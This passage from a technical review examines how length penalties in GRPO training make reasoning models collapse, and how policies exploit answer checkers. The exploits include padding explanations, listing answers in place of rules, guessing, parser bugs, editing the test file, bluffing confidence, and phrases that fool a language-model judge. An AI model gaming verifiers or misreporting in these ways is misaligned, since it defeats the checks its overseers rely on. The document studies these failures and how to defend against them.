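The shortest failure gets a larger advantage than the +1.00 a correct answer gets in a group that is half right. If one of the two middle attempts had been correct, most of the standard deviation would have come from the gap between right and wrong. At λ = 0.000001, the advantages of the shortest and longest failures would have differed by about 0.0014, instead of the 2.68 in the all-wrong group.

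*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for groups in which every answer is correct. Brevity is a more sensible goal in these groups, but the designer still cannot control how strongly the update favors it. Bay and Yearick's figures on unanimous groups suggest that this could matter often.

λ cancels exactly only if the denominator is the standard deviation alone. Implementations often add a small constant to it, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. With a constant of 0.0001 and λ = 0.000001, the advantages in the example shrink by about 31%. The push is still strong, even though the penalty removes only a thousandth of a correct answer's reward per 1,000 tokens.

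### Lee and colleagues' experiment

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested how much the treatment of wrong answers matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of 16 for 1,200 steps. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the reward they print is

$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

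where L is the limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. Every correct answer earns a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, and β sets the weight of the length term on wrong answers. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
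| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

At step 400, accuracy in all five runs is within about two points of the starting model. The four runs that later collapse look more efficient than the fifth because they use fewer tokens.

All three runs with a length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Lee and colleagues conclude that continuous length penalties on wrong answers are the primary cause. But one of the two runs that penalized only correct answers also collapsed, and it ended with the lowest accuracy of all five. Five runs are too few to provide much evidence of a difference. If β had no effect and exactly one run avoided collapse by chance, it would be one of the two correct-only runs 40% of the time.

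Their wider comparison is more persuasive. All eight runs that they class as having continuous penalties on wrong answers collapsed, against one of six with correct-only or yes-or-no penalties. One of the eight, which used a method called GRPO-LEAD, may be misclassified. Its printed reward gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, so its length term applies only to correct answers. That run fell to 55.8%. Counting it in the other group makes the totals seven of seven against two of seven, which is still a large difference. The rewards also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how they treat wrong answers.

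### Whether the explanation holds

Lee and colleagues argue that in groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty steadily pushes wrong answers to be shorter. They also argue that when every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages become infinitely large as the lengths converge, because the standard deviation approaches zero.

The advantages can't do that. If one reward lies d above the group's mean, the other G − 1 rewards must lie below it by d in total. The variance is smallest when they share that shortfall equally, and it then equals d²/(G − 1). No normalised advantage can therefore exceed

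$$\sqrt{G-1},$$

which is 3.87 for a group of 16. A single correct answer among 16 gets exactly that advantage under an ordinary terminal reward. Their proof uses groups of two, where each advantage is +1 or −1 however close the lengths are, and 0 if they are equal. The amplification is real, since a difference of one token can count as much as a difference of a thousand, but it stops at a size that GRPO produces all the time.

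The steady push in mixed groups is also very weak at β = 0.01. An extra 1,000 tokens would change a wrong answer's reward by 0.0012 and its advantage by about 0.003. The brevity bonus on correct answers is 30 times as strong, and all five runs have it. The second correct-only run collapsed, which suggests that this bonus alone can cause collapse.

That leaves all-wrong groups, and their frequency depends on how many problems in the training set the model almost never solves. Lee and colleagues calculate that 2.8% of groups are all wrong on a problem the model solves 20% of the time, compared with 85% on a problem it solves 1% of the time.

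The length term in the printed formula also has the opposite sign from the one in the analysis, which assumes a reward of −βℓ and so penalises long failures. The printed formula penalises short ones. A wrong answer of almost no length loses the full β, while one that uses all 8,192 tokens loses nothing. With this formula, the 1,600-token failure in the earlier example would get the +1.34. Either the formula contains a misprint or the explanation doesn't describe these runs.

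The results weakly support the second possibility. Among the three runs with β above zero, those with a larger β had longer answers at step 400 and collapsed later, as one would expect if β rewarded wrong answers for their length. But the two runs with β = 0 differed in answer length by 1,900 tokens at that step, nearly twice the range across the other three, so the ordering could easily be due to chance.

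One run clearly used a plain linear penalty on every rollout, with reward c − 0.3ℓ/L. Its accuracy was 86.8% at step 400 but 68.0% at the end, when its responses were 561 tokens long. A linear penalty can therefore precede a collapse, though a weight of 0.3 isn't especially small.

Lee and colleagues also report a possible warning sign. In the collapsing runs, the share of groups with identical rewards passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in the stable runs it stayed below 0.35. A high share may mean that the policy's outputs have become too uniform. These groups can't be causing the large updates, because a group with identical rewards produces no update.

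### An adaptive repair

Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, makes three changes. It applies no length term to wrong answers. It gives correct answers a brevity bonus measured against a moving budget of 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. It also adjusts the weight of the bonus during training. The weight starts at 0.02, rises by 2% per adjustment while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% if accuracy has dropped by two points or more. It can reach its ceiling of 0.50 in 163 increases, so it can end up larger than the fixed weight of 0.3 that preceded the collapses.

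*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) had already proposed raising the penalty while accuracy holds and easing it when accuracy falls. ACOER adds the moving budget. Its bonus for a correct answer of length ℓ under budget B is the weight times

$$\frac{\log\bigl(1 + 5(1 - \ell/B)\bigr)}{\log 6}.$$

This expression has no value once ℓ reaches 1.2B, only 2% above the recent average, so any working version has to cap it somewhere.

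| Test | Before training | ACOER |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 tokens | 88.4% / 2,134 tokens |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 78.1% / 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 36.7% / 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

These are good results for a model this small, although the gain on AIME is only two more problems out of 30. On MATH-500's hardest difficulty level, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. GRPO with no length term kept accuracy at 88.8% on MATH-500 while cutting tokens by 26%, so not all of the reduction is due to the penalty.

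It is harder to tell whether ACOER prevents collapse. Training with the fixed correct-only reward collapsed in one run but not in another, so a single ACOER run without collapse could be due to luck.

### Where a correctness gate falls short

A correctness gate applies the length term only to correct answers, so short wrong answers don't score higher than long wrong ones. Accuracy can still fall if the reward for a long correct answer is too low.

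Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, show this clearly. Their method records the shortest correct solution the model has ever found for each problem. A correct answer within 10% of that length earns 1, a longer correct answer earns less, and a wrong answer earns 0. They varied the middle reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
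|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0% / 4,636 tokens | 27.9% / 12,019 tokens |
| 0 | 43.6% / 314 | 7.9% / 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% / 651 | 16.9% / 2,780 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% / 1,417 | 28.8% / 5,350 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% / 2,343 | 35.8% / 7,557 |

Much of the collapse follows from the reward itself. Suppose careful work produces a correct but long answer 90% of the time, and a quick guess is right 20% of the time. If short correct answers earn 1 and long ones earn 0, guessing earns 0.20 on average and careful work earns nothing. If long correct answers earn 0.3 instead, careful work averages 0.27, and at 0.5 it averages 0.45. The recorded length for a problem also never goes back up, so one lucky guess can make every proper solution to that problem count as long from then on.

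With the middle reward at 0.5, the larger Qwen3-8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 93.0% to 94.2%, while its average answer shrank from 5,315 tokens to 756. But Bian and colleagues also replaced GRPO's standard deviation with the number of correct rollouts, to give hard problems more weight. On the smaller model, that change raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.8 points but lowered it on AIME by 6.6, so it didn't clearly help with hard problems.

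Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, found some more drastic failures. They had a language model write 50 reward functions and added each one to a fixed set of rewards for format and correctness. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K for 500 steps with each combination. The fixed rewards alone gave 43.8% accuracy. Three of the additions ruined training:

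| Added reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer correct ones | 3.0% |
| −1 if the true answer appears in the reasoning, +1 otherwise | 5.5% |
| +3 for 100 to 400 characters of reasoning, −1 otherwise | 9.4% |

Ahmadi and colleagues blame aggressive penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. That explanation fits the third reward, which is simply misspecified. Staying within 400 characters gains 4 points, while turning a wrong answer into a correct one gains 4.5. Reasoning past 400 characters is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 89 percentage points.

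The worst of the three has a gate, however, because it gives its bonus only for correct answers. The resulting policy scored poorly even on the reward it was trained on. A correct short answer gets 3 from the fixed check plus the bonus of 5, and a wrong one loses 1.5, so at 3% accuracy the average is about −1.2, ignoring partial credit for near misses. A model with 43.8% accuracy would average about +0.5 without any bonus. The collapse was therefore a failure of training rather than an exploit of the reward. It may have happened because an effective batch of only four rollouts let one lucky short guess determine a whole update.

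### Long correct answers and hard problems

A gated penalty can also discourage correct answers. With a correct-only penalty, a group's success rate p and an average correct length of m, a correct answer of length ℓ has an advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, of

$$(1-p) - \lambda(\ell - pm).$$

Peng and colleagues point out that the formula compares ℓ with pm instead of m, because wrong answers contribute a length reward of zero to the average. They argue that this penalises correct answers too heavily. But for a correct answer of average length, the advantage is (1 − p)(1 − λm), which is the usual advantage, 1 − p, multiplied by the answer's reward after the penalty. At λ = 0.0001 and m = 2,000, the advantage is 20% smaller than usual, and the update still favours the answer.

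A correct answer much longer than the group's average can get a negative advantage. With the same numbers, this happens to any correct answer over 2,500 tokens if 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, and to any over 8,000 tokens if only four are. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also finds this problem in groups where nearly every answer is correct. The update then makes some correct solutions less likely, though on problems the model usually solves anyway.

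Because the break-even λ differs between problems, Peng and colleagues also expect a fixed penalty to be too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. Their remedy, called DDCA, compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the pressure by the group's success rate. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO with linear penalty | DDCA |
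|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 81.2% / 1,683 tokens | 76.1% / 421 | 85.0% / 1,211 |
| R1-Distill, AIME 2025 | 21.9% / 12,158 | 23.3% / 10,160 | 26.5% / 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 86.9% / 1,700 | 77.2% / 224 | 86.9% / 672 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | 31.1% / 8,301 | 27.5% / 6,437 | 29.8% / 6,109 |

DDCA did better than the linear penalty in all four rows, but the losses didn't follow the predicted pattern. The linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest test, where it removed up to 87% of the tokens. The cancellation of λ might explain this, because easy problems produce many all-correct groups, in which even a lenient penalty acts at full strength.

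### Recipes that kept accuracy

Several methods change the normalisation so that the size of the penalty still matters. Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other rollouts but don't divide by the standard deviation, so α still limits how much length can matter. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they cut tokens by about half on GSM8K with similar accuracy, by 30% on MATH with a one-point loss in accuracy, and by 16% on AIME 2024 with a slight gain. However, they trained for only 100 steps, which may be too few to reveal a collapse, since Lee and colleagues' runs all still looked healthy at step 400.

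*APR* (2026) avoids the cancellation with dynamic sampling, which keeps only mixed groups. Wei and colleagues normalise correctness and length separately before combining them, and adjust the two weights during training. They also penalise answers that are longer or shorter than a target, which is the average length of the correct answers to that problem. If no answer is correct, the target becomes the maximum length, so the length term favours longer attempts, whereas a linear penalty favours shorter ones.

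Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, correct the signs of the advantages. They give a reward of −1 to any answer that exceeds the length limit, so in a group with three ordinary failures and one overlong one, the ordinary failures would each get an advantage of +0.58. Their method sets positive advantages for wrong answers to zero and keeps advantages for correct answers positive. They combined this with a gated length penalty and a reduced weight on text written after the model first reaches the answer. The combination cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average length on four tests from 7,591 tokens to 4,656 and raised its average accuracy from 69.3% to 71.1%. Plain GRPO reached 71.3% with 7,263 tokens, and scored two to three points higher on the AIME problems.

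Applying a length penalty to wrong answers doesn't always cause collapse. Aggarwal and Welleck applied their target-length penalty to right and wrong answers alike for 700 steps, and the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only about one point below the same model trained without a length target. Their penalty also applies to answers that are too short, so the model can't keep raising its reward by making wrong answers shorter. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that GRPO with a length penalty weighted at 0.1 shortened answers on MATH-500 while preserving accuracy.

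In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimiser matters more than the penalty. They gave zero reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens, even a correct one. Under this penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO steadily lost accuracy on AIME. This counts somewhat against Lee and colleagues' claim that yes-or-no penalties are immune to collapse, though a gradual decline is milder than a collapse.

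They then divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, which recovered about three points of accuracy at the same length. They also raised the cap on how much one update can increase a token's probability. The old cap had mostly affected rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Finally, they added dynamic sampling because, at the start of training, all 16 rollouts had scored zero on nearly half the problems, mainly by running over the length limit.

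| Model and test | Before training | DLER |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH | 84.3% / 5,500 tokens | 87.0% / 1,652 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.8% / 16,916 | 34.4% / 3,551 |
| R1-Distill 7B, MATH | 93.6% / 3,999 | 94.2% / 1,634 |
| R1-Distill 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.4% / 13,241 | 55.6% / 3,230 |

Liu, Dong and colleagues tried other length penalties with the same recipe, including L1-Max and Laser. Changing the penalty only traded accuracy against length, and none of the penalties clearly beat simple truncation on both. Laser models trained with this recipe were more accurate than those released by Laser's inventors, with similar or shorter responses.

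The recipe worked less well on a stronger model with 8 billion parameters. It cut the average length from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, but accuracy on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The paper attributes this drop to training problems that were too easy for the model. Adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model restored accuracy to 66.7% without further training, with an average length of 3,237 tokens.

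## How policies exploit answer checkers

A policy can also earn the terminal reward without solving the problem, because the reward depends on what the verifier accepts. A mathematics verifier must find the final answer in the text and convert it to a standard form before comparing it with the answer key, and either step can go wrong. Tests for code check only the inputs they include, so a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs.

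Answer checkers can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in unexpected ways. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. Unit tests and most language models used as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers.

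GRPO gives a wrong answer that passes the checker the same advantage as a right answer in the same group. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record can't be used to tell the two apart. The record contains prompts, responses and verdicts, and it would be identical if every accepted response were correct. An alarm that uses only this record therefore goes off equally often whether or not the policy is hacking the checker. Detecting false positives requires other information about correctness, such as a person's knowledge of the task.

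They also trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model had seen examples that copied the hint. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its test answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

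As a remedy, they audit some of the accepted responses to find out which are correct. They then add a correction to each update that pushes against the errors found, leaving out any part that would change how fast acceptance grows. The model got 97.2% of the test prompts right when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The test was favourable because the audits never erred and all the errors came from one obvious shortcut.

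### Answers without the intended content

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut in a task about trains. The model gets descriptions of several trains and their cars, along with each train's direction, and has to write a logical rule that explains why some go east and others go west. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the directions. A model can therefore pass by listing each train's direction (e.g. train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west).

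To detect this, Helff and colleagues check each answer twice, once on the original problem and once on a copy in which every train and car has a new name. A rule about red cars passes both checks, while a list of names passes only the first. The test uses only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

GPT-5 models and Olmo 3 took the shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Together, the models took 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Sometimes the answer looked like a general rule but named individual cars, which makes the shortcut harder to spot by eye.

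Helff and colleagues attribute the difference between models to training with verifiable rewards. The models differ in many other ways, so the better evidence is their experiment with two copies of the same model, trained identically except for the verifier. With the original check as the reward, a gap between scores on the original and renamed problems opened midway through training and kept widening, whereas with the renamed check it stayed near zero.

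Renaming is an easy defence, but it blocks only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that listed the colour and length of every car in each eastbound train could pass both checks without capturing any pattern the trains share.

### Right answers by guess and check

A model can also reach a correct final answer by searching when the designer wanted a derivation. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for this in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They counted a solution as hacked if it used guessing, enumeration or numerical search in place of the step the problem was meant to test. In physics, for example, a model might recall a plausible formula and check only that it fits the numbers given.

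The rate rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Among answers that counted as correct, the hacked share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

These figures depend on a detector, a majority vote of three language models. On a set of 300 solutions labelled by PhD-level experts, the detector agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but that holds only when hacking is common. If h is the true rate, the detector flags

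$$0.61h + 0.17(1-h),$$

which is larger than h whenever h is below about 30%. The low rate on easy problems suggests fewer false alarms there, but the rates for several of the stronger models could be too high.

Some of the hacking labels are also debatable. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is correct. This is a good solution if the designer wants the factors, and a false positive only if the designer wanted a number-theoretic argument.

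Ren and colleagues also tried prompts that banned shortcuts and let the model declare that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The results for the standard prompt and the strictest one were:

| | Standard prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked solutions | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Answers that match the key | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Correct and not hacked | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

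Most of the lost score had come from shortcuts, though the prompt also made the models give up on some problems they could solve properly. These results don't show that terminal rewards caused the shortcuts. GPT-4.1, which had the highest rate, is an older model without extended reasoning.

### Parser bugs and weak tests

Some verifiers contain bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built verifiers with common mistakes and tested them on generated wrong answers (fuzzing). One mathematics verifier checked only the first number in a response, not the final answer, and passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. A code verifier passed 55% of wrong programs, partly because it accepted programs that only printed the expected result. Checking the returned value cut this to 26%, and adding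 hidden tests cut it to zero.

A search using only the rewards found an exploit in the mathematics verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. However, it chose from a fixed pool of prepared responses, while a language model would have to generate the exploit itself.

Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker. It accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right value in a sentence without giving a proper final answer. A stricter checker rejected those ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers in the sample, though Ray warns that stricter checkers can reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

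Weak tests are harder to remove, because they come with the data. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how they affect training. The programming exercises in MBPP have about three tests each, and a later project added about 105 more per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and only the added tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main predictions in advance.

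The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new exercises the models trained on the strong tests were only 0.20 points better, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Zhang scored the new exercises with strong tests, which should if anything have favoured the models trained on them, so the small gap is fairly convincing.

Part of the inflation came from flaws in the added tests. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them, about 48% were really wrong. But the share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. In the largest category, all 55 programs were different. A policy can't easily learn to exploit weak tests if each exercise lets through a different mistake, though a larger model or one trained for longer might still learn a pattern.

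A designer can find the weak tests before training. For each exercise, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives that training later rewarded. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of those false positives.

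### When the policy can edit the test

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives the policy a much simpler exploit. The task is to combine numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The policy can edit both its solution file and the test file, and the training reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate program checks the arithmetic, so the researchers can count every rollout that passes the test with a wrong solution.

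Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to hack this environment through reinforcement learning alone. In another experiment, six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The few bad examples made the damage much worse than it was with reinforcement learning alone. Removing examples with wrong solutions before training prevented this.

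*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a second reward, learned from human demonstrations, for outputs that resemble them. Even though 10% of the demonstrations hacked the test, the trained model rarely did, and its accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained on the true reward. This may work because a policy that hacks in most rollouts no longer resembles demonstrations that hack in one out of ten. The method needs mostly good demonstrations, and the paper doesn't claim that it always prevents hacking. For this exploit, a designer could also just make the test file read-only.

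### Why guessing pays

A policy doesn't need a faulty verifier to earn reward without knowing the answer. If it has a 10% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.1 on average under the terminal reward, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring teaches models to bluff. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns

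$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q along with its answer. Their method, RLCR, subtracts the squared error of that confidence from the terminal reward R:

$$R - (q - R)^2.$$

A policy with probability p of being right maximizes its average reward by reporting confidence q = p, which gives it p². This reward rises with p, so the policy still has an incentive to solve problems. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence and −0.8 if it claims certainty. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, RLCR cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, with little change in accuracy. The model still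 guesses, but users can recognize guesses by their low stated confidence.

Rewarding abstention directly is delicate. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay a fixed amount b for a claim no one checks and r for an attempt that passes a check. In one task, a model says whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if the input works. If it answers "correct", it earns b without a check. On a buggy program, the honest attempt earns pr on average, where p is the chance that the model finds a working input. Honesty therefore pays only if

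$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One coding model found an input that exposed the bug in a buggy program 73.5% of the time. If finding such an input earns a reward of r = 1, looking for one earns 0.735 on average. A reward of 0.8 for an unchecked "correct" would therefore favour calling buggy programs correct.

Experiments tested the rule in seven settings with models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended with the model nearly always bluffing. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also avoided this outcome, because practice raised the success rate p before bluffing had replaced the honest attempts. A further experiment tested this explanation by comparing the real check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. With pr/b at 0.95 on a logic task, all four runs with the real check recovered, ending at 68% to 85%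 honest answers, while all four runs with the lottery ended with the model nearly always bluffing.

Raising the reward for honest attempts further eventually makes models reject correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, because training them to answer "buggy" also affected their answers on programs without bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend starting with a high reward for attempts and lowering it once the model has improved. On a harder logic task, this kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs, while training at the same final ratio from the start left it at most 47% honest.

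The same arithmetic applies to rewarding an unchecked "I don't know". One model answered 70% of its grade-school mathematics problems correctly, so an abstention reward above 0.7 made always abstaining worth more than always attempting an answer. An abstention reward of zero would make the model guess every time. Neither reward separates the problems the model should attempt from those it shouldn't, unless its chance of success differs between them and it can tell the difference.

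### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Most experiments can't measure how wrong a verifier is, because they have nothing better to compare it with. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a model explains why access rules allow or block an AI agent's action, and a program can compute the true quality of every explanation. The rules use ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of an email, and the model has to cite the ones that caused the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision.

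The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient set that the explanation covers), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. In one rollout, the model cited eight features, of which three mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, so the true reward was 0.55. A sufficiency check, which tests only whether the cited features guarantee the decision, gave this explanation a perfect score because adding irrelevant features can't stop the relevant ones from being sufficient.

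Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of eight verifiers, one exact and seven flawed. True faithfulness started at 0.731. In the table, selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Entries with two values show the results of two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Final true faithfulness | Steps without an update |
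|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Treats similar features as one | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
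| Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

Under the sufficiency check, the reported reward on new cases reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The length of the text hardly changed, so monitoring length alone would have missed the padding. Rewarding recall alone produced the same padding.

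The decision-only verifier is the ordinary terminal reward applied to this task. Nearly every rollout got the decision right, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. A perfect score on this check doesn't show whether the explanations are improving.

The verifier that lacked one access rule scored explanations far too low but still ranked them almost correctly. It did little harm because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. The language-model judge also did no measurable harm, although its scores during training were too high and the researchers had informally expected hacking.

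### What an audit can predict

Arunkumar and colleagues' audit requires no training. It scores prepared explanations with both the flawed and the exact verifier, then records the selection error and whether the flawed scores are too high or too low on average. A short pilot run shows how often groups get identical rewards. They fitted the final loss of faithfulness, compared with exact training, as

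$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \, s \, u,$$

where s is the selection error, u is the share of steps that produce an update, and β is 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the measured loss was 0.20. For the decision-only verifier, it predicts less than half the actual loss.

They conclude that a designer who can't avoid errors should prefer a verifier that scores too low. The table supports this only weakly. Misreading 15% of features led to about the same selection error and loss as the sufficiency check. The sufficiency check looks more harmful in the formula because it produced that loss with fewer updates.

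A replication in different software gives better support. The sufficiency check caused losses of 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while misreading 15% of features caused losses of only 0.018 and 0.012. The sufficiency check caused a loss in all ten replication runs, and in seven the loss exceeded two standard errors. Padding also reappeared in the replication.

The size of the loss did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For one configuration, the formula had predicted a loss of 0.311, but the measured loss was 0.084. Changing the number of trained weights, their numerical precision or the length of training didn't explain the difference. But starting from a better model turned one negligible loss into a clear one, which suggests that a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit the verifier. A designer can therefore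 use the audit to identify a risk of padding or a lack of signal, but can't yet use it to predict how large the loss will be.

Arunkumar and colleagues also ported 14 public access policies to their system. The padding carried over to policies the model hadn't trained on, where it was not penalized. The padded model had the highest overall score of six models, 0.779, although its precision was close to the lowest. These policies were too easy for training on them to reveal any damage, since even the exact verifier produced no update in 85 of 150 steps.

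The benign result for that language-model judge doesn't hold for all judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it as an answer. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses that the judge approved. Training the judge on its known mistakes cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that it wrongly accepted.

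### How much noise training can tolerate

Researchers disagree about whether an imperfect verifier is good enough. Much of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of error. An error is random if it doesn't depend on what the policy wrote, beyond whether the answer was right. Let ρ<sup>+</sup> be the chance of accepting a wrong answer and ρ<sup>−</sup> the chance of rejecting a right one. Gupta and Joshi show that the average reward is then

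$$\rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\,R,$$

where R is the correct reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes the first term. Random errors therefore shrink the average difference between right and wrong answers without reversing it, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, 70% of the signal remains.

Experiments mostly support this. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals, although a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of every rollout in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

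Noise rates are also hard to compare because they can be measured per feature or per rollout. When Arunkumar and colleagues' verifier has a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, it makes at least one mistake in 80% of rollouts.

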